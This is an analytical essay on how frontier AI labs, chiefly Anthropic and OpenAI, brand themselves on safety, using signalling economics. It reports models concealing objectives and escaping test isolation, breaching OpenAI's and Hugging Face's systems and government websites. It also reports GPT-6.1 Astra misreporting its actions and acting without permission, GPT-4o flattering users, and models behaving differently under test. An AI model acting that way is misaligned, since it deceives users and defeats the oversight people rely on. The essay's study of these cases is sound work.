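# How Frontier AI Labs Present Themselves on Safety

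## What a safety brand is and when it can be believed

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for customers, staff, investors and government goodwill, and most of them talk about safety as they do so, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. OpenAI started with a cautious charter and later argued that releasing models step by step is the safe course. Google DeepMind speaks of "responsible" AI. Safe Superintelligence Inc. put safety in its name (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in most or all cognitive tasks). Elon Musk's xAI instead set itself against AI that it considers "woke" or too cautious.

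Frontier labs are companies that develop, or aim to develop, AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. In marketing, a company's positioning is how it wants a chosen audience to see it as different from its rivals. A safety brand is positioning based on a claim about how safe a lab's systems or conduct are. The claim may be true or false, but it must set the lab apart. A precaution that every lab takes doesn't give any of them a safety brand, though it may make the world safer.

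### Five things labs call safety

The most serious meaning of "safety" is preventing catastrophe, including people losing control of an AI system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one such danger as an AI with enough autonomy and access to carry out sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of its successors. Work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, mostly falls under this meaning.

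Preventing misuse is a separate aim, because the harm starts with a person. The same policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. The two aims overlap because misuse can also be catastrophic, but a perfectly obedient model would solve the first problem and make misuse worse.

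Labs also use "safety" to mean content moderation, which is keeping a chatbot from producing abuse, sexual material or slanted politics, and to mean reliability, which is whether a system does what the customer asked. The change in wording from one sense to another can be very small. On web pages such as *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic describes its aim as AI that is "reliable, interpretable, and steerable"; on the personal site of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the description is "steerable, interpretable and safe".

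The fifth sense is protecting national security. The worry is that a foreign state will steal a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) or build stronger AI first.

These aims can conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, trying to prevent misuse, refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War responded by designating the company a national security risk. A less visible conflict involves business customers, who want a supplier that keeps none of their data, although such a supplier has trouble spotting criminals among its users. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) offers a way around this by storing the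 data in cloud systems that the customer controls. A lab that simply calls itself safe therefore has not said which of five things it is promising, and good work on one is weak evidence of good work on the others.

### Why outsiders cannot check

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an experience good, which they can judge only after opening the bottle. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Repairs are the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers still worry after a repair that they may have paid for work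 that was unnecessary or never done.

Some kinds of AI safety don't have this problem. A firm that uses a model to write software soon learns whether it is reliable, and anyone can see what a chatbot declines to write. Protection against catastrophe, however, is an almost pure credence good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The careless lab then has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the careful lab has about a 98% chance. An observer who starts with even odds on which kind of lab it is and sees no disaster in ten years should be only about 55% confident that the lab is careful.

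AI is a harder case than car repair in two respects. First, a mechanic generally knows what was wrong with the car, whereas a lab may not know how safe its own model is. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Anthropic (2026) had already conceded in February 2026 that ruling out a dangerous level of research ability in its models was getting harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Second, a bad repair hurts the car's owner, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the lab, so even a customer who could see the risk would have only a weak reason to pay to reduce it.

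Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested in an experiment four things that might discipline sellers of credence goods: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. None of them carries over to AI intact. Liability works if the seller can pay for the damage, but Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Reputation works only if failures come to light while there is still time to punish them. Competition gives sellers a reason to improve only what buyers can see. Verification looks the most promising because an outside evaluator with an employee's access can inspect what a customer cannot, but the evaluator has the same trouble measuring alignment as the lab.

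A slogan solves none of these problems because it is cheap talk, a claim that takes little or no effort to make whether it is true or false. Streb and Torrens (2012) argue in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* that dishonest sellers drive good products off the market and also turn language into cheap talk. In their model, adding some people who mean what they say makes trade more likely only if a further condition on traceability holds.

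Events in September 2026 show how little a lab can give up by calling for a slowdown. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined him. By September 19, Anthropic was considering launching a model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This didn't strictly contradict Amodei's essay, which asked everyone to slow down together. But a lab that endorses a collective slowdown gives up nothing until someone actually slows, and pledges that rivals sign together raise the same difficulty.

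### When a commitment separates the careful from the careless

To persuade a sceptic, a careful lab has to do something that a careless lab would not copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 for job applicants. Employers cannot observe ability directly, but if studying is easier for able people, employers can identify them by their degrees, even if the course taught them nothing useful for the job.

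For labs, let *B* be the value of a safety brand that people believe. A commitment separates the two kinds of lab when

cost to the careful lab < *B* < cost to the careless lab.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety brand is worth 10 to each of two labs and a slogan costs 1. Each lab would gain 9 by adopting the slogan, so both do, and listeners learn nothing from it. Suppose they then judge each lab equally likely to be careful or careless, and the brand's value falls to 5. Both labs still come out 4 ahead, and a lab that dropped the slogan alone might look careless, so both keep using it.

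Now suppose the commitment is a binding delay before the next model. The careful lab would lose 6 from the delay, and the careless lab would lose 14. The careful lab accepts because it still gains 10 − 6 = 4, while the careless lab refuses because it would end up at 10 − 14 = −4. Observers can therefore infer that a lab that accepts the delay is careful.

The promise distinguishes the two labs only because the careful lab loses 6 from the delay and the careless lab loses 14. A plausible reason for the difference is that the careful lab would have spent some of that time on safety work anyway and values the result, while the careless lab gets nothing it wants in return for the lost months. If both labs lost the same amount, no brand value would lead one to promise and the other to refuse. The promise must also be binding, because a careless lab that could quietly drop the delay after a week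 might lose 3 instead of 14, and it would then readily promise.

The signal weakens as the brand becomes more valuable. If *B* is 16, the careless lab still gains 2 after paying 14, so it makes the commitment too. The more customers and investors will pay for a reputation for safety, the more a commitment must cost a careless lab before it is evidence that a lab takes safety seriously.

The model also assumes that labs differ only in how careful they are. Real labs also differ in wealth and in how far ahead they are, and both affect how much a lab loses by delaying. The table adds two more hypothetical labs to the original pair.

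| Lab | Cost of the delay | Gain if *B* = 10 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Careless | 14 | −4 | No |
| Careless, but rich or far ahead | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Careful, but short of money or behind | 12 | −2 | No |

An observer who treats accepting a delay as proof of care will misjudge both of the new labs. Whether a lab accepts also depends on whether it has enough money and a large enough lead to withstand the delay, so acceptance is evidence of care only after accounting for both.

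### Anthropic, the usual comparison

People often compare other labs with Anthropic, and it has made enough commitments to test the model on. Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the company ties its legal form to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so they have given up less control than this structure suggests.

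Anthropic's central argument is what Amodei calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes the aim as showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially, and so getting AI companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the mechanism. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the plan contains a tension, because Anthropic's pull on other labs is strongest when it leads, and a lab that leads also speeds up the field.

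There are reasons to doubt the mechanism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes it but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever Anthropic admires, which could mislead rivals about what recruits care about. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, argues that rival labs' similar safety frameworks (published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards) do not prove that Anthropic set off a race to the top, because regulatory pressure on all the labs could also explain the similarity. That objection is fair, but Anthropic may also have influenced rivals through regulation, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A successful race to the top would also remove a practice's value to Anthropic's brand, because every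 lab would have adopted it.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the most prominent of these practices. The first version took effect in September 2023. According to GovAI, it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On the model above, that was a strong signal, because the promise applied regardless of what rivals did and could have become very expensive to keep.

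Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, 3.4, effective since July 8, 2026, Anthropic says it cannot unilaterally commit to following its own recommendations for the industry, because if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its new safety roadmap sets public goals, "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is if every competitor with such a model can already make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks.

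The reasoning about a lone pause is serious, and the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases. But the new text is a weaker signal than the old, because Anthropic's clearest promise now applies to a situation where it has a significant lead, which is when a lab loses least by delaying. In exchange, Anthropic added a commitment to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. This helps with verification, and it is harder for a careless lab to do because such a lab would have more to hide.

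On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. He argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company was also moving more than 100 people, some of them senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

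Anthropic could afford the training delay, which limits what the delay proves. Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion in October, against roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and it can keep selling its existing AI models during the delay. Anthropic also set the delay itself and can end it at any time, so it is not binding in the sense the model requires. The company's share price rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that shareholders did not see the delay as a sacrifice, although weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking may also have moved the price. The rise is not evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, because in the model a careful lab also comes out ahead when it accepts a delay. The transfer of staff is probably a better signal than the delay, because it seems harder for rivals to copy.

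Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is stronger evidence because the company did not control the consequences. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the government's designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the fight could harm its reputation and put off customers however it ended. A careless lab would have had little reason to hold out. But the dispute shows that Anthropic was willing to accept harm to its business to limit misuse, which is different from being concerned about losing control of its models.

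Even a perfect signal would only show how labs compare with one another. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. On that view, six weeks could show that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors even if it is still far from careful enough.

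### Working out whom a message is for

The value of a brand depends on who believes it, but labs often don't state their audience. Readers can help identify it by looking at where a statement appeared, whom it addresses, what it promises, and who could act on that promise. The audience is easy to identify for Anthropic's share prospectus, a securities filing addressed to prospective investors, who can choose whether to buy shares. Amodei's November essay appeared on a personal website that anyone can read, but it sets out five principles for legislation, which only lawmakers can pass.

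Comparing what a lab says in different venues can reveal more than reading any one statement closely. Nolan found Anthropic's prospectus startling, with about 94 of its roughly 300 pages given to risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz read the same filing as a toned-down document in which Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They can both be right, because Nolan compares the filing with what other companies tell investors, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, and Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A prospectus is also biased toward disclosing risks, because a company that discloses a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true.

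The evidence about which audience a lab has in mind varies in strength. Sometimes the lab names the audience. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous its models could be, says it produces evidence for "decision-makers in national security, policy, and industry", and Amodei says the race to the top works through recruits, customers and the media. In other cases, an observer has to infer the audience from what the lab does. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may have been meant to reassure its own staff or customers abroad, but that is a guess about motive, and a refusal on principle would look the same from outside.

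The strongest and scarcest evidence of a safety brand is that people took a job, signed a contract, bought shares or changed a law because of the safety claim. The Sociology of Business, a newsletter on brands, holds that researchers join Anthropic, and governments and companies license its models, because they trust it. Establishing that would require separating the effect of trust from the effects of pay, price and model quality. More than 100 customers worked with Anthropic on its data safeguards, which shows that they cared about privacy and misuse, but not whether they would have paid extra for protection against catastrophe. For recruits, the main evidence is Amodei's own account of what they told the companies they turned down.

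## OpenAI: from a cautious charter to safety through gradual release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was making promises about safety years before Anthropic existed, and Dario Amodei worked there when it made some of them. Its promises have changed a good deal since then. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. By 2025 it was presenting the safe course as iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each one. In September 2026 it scrapped a model weeks before launch because of the results of its own safety tests.

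### A nonprofit's promises

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. In the launch post, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which made safety a limit on sharing. They gave more space to their promise that the research would be free of any need to make money.

That promise was probably meant for researchers. The launch coincided with the biggest technical conference on AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), and co-founder Ilya Sutskever came from Google. Unlike Google, a nonprofit could offer researchers freedom from commercial pressure. On an early mission page, OpenAI told the same readers that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected to keep some technologies private in the long term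 when there were safety concerns.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

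OpenAI sacrificed almost nothing by making this promise in 2018, when no project was close to AGI, though keeping it could mean giving up its whole business. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and had good enough values, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". A careless lab could have signed the same clause, confident that no competitor would ever qualify. The clause did give staff and critics a text to hold the company to, so dropping it would be somewhat embarrassing, but far less serious for OpenAI than giving up its business.

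OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter therefore already contained the reasoning behind OpenAI's later message, along with the promise to step aside. Those best placed to act on the Charter were AI researchers choosing an employer, and rival labs that might one day accept its offer of help.

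### GPT-2 and the capped profit

OpenAI first publicly applied its cautious approach in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It published only a small version and withheld the full model, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news or spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse.

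Some researchers accused OpenAI of courting publicity. OpenAI gave up little by withholding the model, because it had no product to sell and the decision brought it far more attention than an ordinary release would have. But the staged release also demonstrated a method of publishing a weak model, watching what people do with it, and then publishing a stronger one. OpenAI hoped to start a discussion among researchers about when the field should hold results back.

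In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money, and investors became one of its audiences. OpenAI called the new arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. The cap let OpenAI promise investors a chance to make money while assuring everyone else that profit would not become its main goal.

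In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter's promise to step aside and the profit cap as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI said the cap reduced the temptation to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Neither safeguard is part of its message today. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the principles it published in 2026 don't include the promise.

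The same post said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and this is the claim that has lasted. If it is right, a lab that stays behind the frontier for safety's sake loses the means to do good safety research. The claim is plausible, since researchers cannot study deception in a model that is too weak to deceive. It is also convenient, because it gives a commercial lab a safety reason to build what it would want to build anyway.

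### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made its most concrete safety pledge. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The announcement was also a job advertisement, aimed mainly at machine learning researchers who might work on alignment.

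Computing power is scarce and expensive, so a pledge like this could have been a strong signal. But the phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount while OpenAI kept buying more. If, hypothetically, its computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the pledge would come to only 2% of the total by the end. Outsiders also could not check whether the team received its share.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That can be a sensible way to organize safety research, but it gave outsiders no number they could check.

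### Gradual release becomes the safety message

By March 2025, OpenAI had a new account of its own history. *How we think about safety and alignment* listed "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles" among the company's core principles and said that OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single leap. On that view, it could prepare only by treating the weak models of the day with more caution than they deserved, and OpenAI now gave this as the reason for its reluctance to release GPT-2. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a long series of improving systems, and thought it could prepare better by learning from each system in use.

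Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that this rewrote the history. He argued that OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2, releasing it in increments and sharing lessons at each stage. He feared that the new account would make caution look alarmist unless someone could prove an imminent danger. OpenAI took nine months to release the model in four sizes, which supports his argument. The length of the wait between stages has changed since then, and so has who must justify it.

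The following month OpenAI revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's growth, can accept or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees their decisions.

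The revision added a clause about competitors. If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other lab. These conditions are substantive, and the argument behind the clause, which Anthropic adopted ten months later, is that one lab's restraint does little good if others carry on. But the clause differs sharply from the 2018 Charter, which described what OpenAI would give up if a rival was careful.

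The policy is a technical document, and its most likely users are regulators, safety researchers and large customers. In a companion document for lawmakers, published in May 2026, OpenAI explained how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

Critics have paid more attention to a change in OpenAI's tax filings, where American nonprofits state their mission every year. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" had been removed. An earlier version described AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to generate financial return. Willison (2026) traced the wording year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that the 2024 filing cut nearly all of it, leaving only the aim to ensure that AGI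 "benefits all of humanity".

The deletion of "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2024 wording is almost exactly the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, which did not contain "safely" either. But the Charter's next sentence committed OpenAI to building "safe and beneficial AGI", and a long passage on safety followed, while the filing has nothing after the mission sentence. Few people read tax filings for reassurance about safety, so the deletion tells us little about how OpenAI wanted the public to see it. The removal of the phrase about financial return probably matters more, because it matches a change in how the company works.

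Altman's message to ordinary users became more permissive in October 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now relax the rules. It would "treat adult users like adults" and let verified adults generate erotica. After criticism, he added that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". This concerned content moderation, and a lab can consistently be relaxed about erotica and strict about biological weapons. But the change came two months after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT, so readers who had that case in mind would have seen Altman loosening the kind of safety that had most recently failed.

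In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and found that OpenAI had dropped the promise to step aside and put less emphasis on AGI. On his personal blog that month, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". His solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This view gives OpenAI a principled reason for dropping the clause, though it also requires the least of a company that wants to keep competing. The Charter treated a race as the danger and one careful winner as an acceptable result. If any single winner is dangerous, as Altman later argued, helping a rival to win would make no sense.

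OpenAI described the new approach as an expansion of iterative deployment, arguing that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" (quoted in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*). heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* highlighted the promise of "universal prosperity" and questions about how to share the gains from automation. That language is of little use to researchers but suits voters and governments, who had far more power over OpenAI by 2026 than in 2018. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the old promise stands.

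### Does the argument for gradual release hold?

The argument for iterative deployment holds only if progress comes in steps, the harm at each step is recoverable, developers learn things from use that they can't learn from tests, and they apply those lessons before the next step. Events in the summer of 2026 raised doubts about all four conditions.

During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence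 that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety.

Learning from one model helps with the next only if the two are reasonably alike. If AI takes over much of the work of building AI, each generation could differ from the last far more than people are used to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development revived fears of this. OpenAI shares those fears. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" over the rapid rise of machine intelligence, and the company repeated his words in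 its *AI policy window*.

OpenAI's reply is that labs should agree to keep the steps small. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs limit how far new systems can exceed human abilities and show that their safeguards are adequate at each threshold before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they did not specify where the first threshold should lie or how a lab would pass the check. The small steps, which in 2025 were a prediction about technology, are now something labs would have to enforce on one another. This position is easier to defend, but it depends on rivals agreeing.

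Developers also have to survive a mistake to learn from it. Many of OpenAI's mistakes have been easy to undo. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and it withdrew the update within days. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

Other harms, such as a child's death or an attack with a biological weapon, cannot be undone by a software update. Models may also cause harm before they are released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control come from models that a company uses internally, which could, for example, tamper with their successors. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so releasing the model more gradually would not have prevented it.

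OpenAI's answer is the Preparedness Framework, which is supposed to prevent irreversible harm by stopping a release or, at the Critical level, requiring safeguards during development. In 2023 OpenAI also said that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes that where harm would be permanent, safety depends on judgments made before release, which the lessons of earlier releases can only help to inform. OpenAI can also reduce the damage from misuse by limiting who gets a model, though in at least one case the request to do so came from outside the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time.

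The claim that public use reveals problems that tests cannot has better support. OpenAI's tests had not flagged GPT-4o's flattery as a reason to stop, but users noticed it at once. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among the findings of its earlier work with OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI argued that no amount of laboratory testing could predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, which is surely right for a product as popular as ChatGPT.

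But users can only report problems they notice, such as flattery, needless refusals and wrong answers. They can't report what a model successfully hides from them. A year of trouble-free use is therefore good evidence that a chatbot is reliable, but not that it would stay under control with more power. OpenAI does not depend on users alone. It has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and it uses several safeguards in case one fails. These are good practices, but a lab could adopt them without releasing any models.

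The weakest point of gradual release is timing, because lessons from one model have to be applied quickly to the next. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, released two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called this "breakneck speed". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while preparing its next models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model days later with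 stronger safeguards.

Later in September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. At least one of these breaches, of an Australian government system, dated from June, so the disclosure doesn't establish that the August safeguards had failed. It took three months for that breach to affect a decision about training, and by then OpenAI had moved on to another generation of models.

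OpenAI can fairly say that the pauses are the method working as intended. On September 28, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Waiting for a written argument before continuing is close to the opposite of learning by release. OpenAI hasn't abandoned iterative deployment, but it now asks for evidence before training of its strongest models continues.

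### What it cost to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that might be unsafe.

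News reports differed on how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay, whereas *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff's account fits Ray's, since OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models instead. OpenAI released one of those models, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

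Shelving a model is evidence of care if a careful lab would find it worth the cost and a careless lab would not. The cost is the profit the lab gives up, minus the losses it avoids by not selling a defective product. A careful lab also counts the harm to other people that it would never have to pay for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a launch would earn 14, harm to others comes to 5 and a reputation for safety is worth 10. In a quiet year, a misbehaving model might cost its maker 2 in lost customers and lawsuits. Shelving it would then cost 12, and only a careful lab, which also counts the 5 in harm to others, would do so. After a summer of incidents, with customers and officials watching closely, the model might cost its maker 8. Shelving it would then cost only 6, so a careless lab would do so too, and the decision would no longer be evidence of care.

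| | Cost to a careful lab | Cost to a careless lab | Who shelves the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 14 − 2 − 5 = 7 | 14 − 2 = 12 | Only the careful lab |
| After a summer of incidents | 14 − 8 − 5 = 1 | 14 − 8 = 6 | Both |

GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like the second row. Its faults were partly reliability problems, which customers discover for themselves. A business that asks an agent to tidy a database does not want it to open other systems and then misreport what it did, so even a lab that cared only about revenue had reason to wait. OpenAI was also already selling other new models, so it lost less by waiting.

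A shortage of computing capacity may have given OpenAI another reason to slow down. Earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computers loses less by postponing a popular product. But a shortage does not explain why OpenAI told a newspaper that its model had become more deceptive, when it could have blamed capacity or said nothing about a model it had not yet launched.

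That disclosure is the best reason to take the decision seriously. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, although labs may have dropped others without telling anyone. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The shelving shows that OpenAI could stop a launch because of its tests, but not that it would do so if customers couldn't see the faults and it had nothing else to sell.

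The training pause of the previous week is probably a better signal. Customers don't use a model that is still in training, so worries about a defective product explain less of the decision. Lost training time also sets back every later model, and OpenAI said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. But it had also said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and only OpenAI could judge whether that condition was met.

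Jain gave an interview to a business newspaper, and Beaumont noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when Altman was also to address OpenAI's developer conference. So two likely audiences, officials and business customers, were about to hear from the company anyway. OpenAI's staff were probably another, since its researchers had raised the concerns about the model and Siddiqui reported that safety worries had already led to resignations. The timing may be a coincidence, because the model was due in October and OpenAI had to decide around then.

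In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* turned the episode into a general message that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI had earlier treated release as a source of safety, but now it offered slower release as evidence of safety. Its message to governments kept more of the old language, applying the idea of iterative deployment to law. OpenAI urged them to establish safeguards immediately, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves.

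### Outside assessors and what they may publish

After Anthropic said it would bring in outside evaluators, Altman had also promised on September 12 that OpenAI's independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. If OpenAI kept this promise, outsiders could check some of its safety claims.

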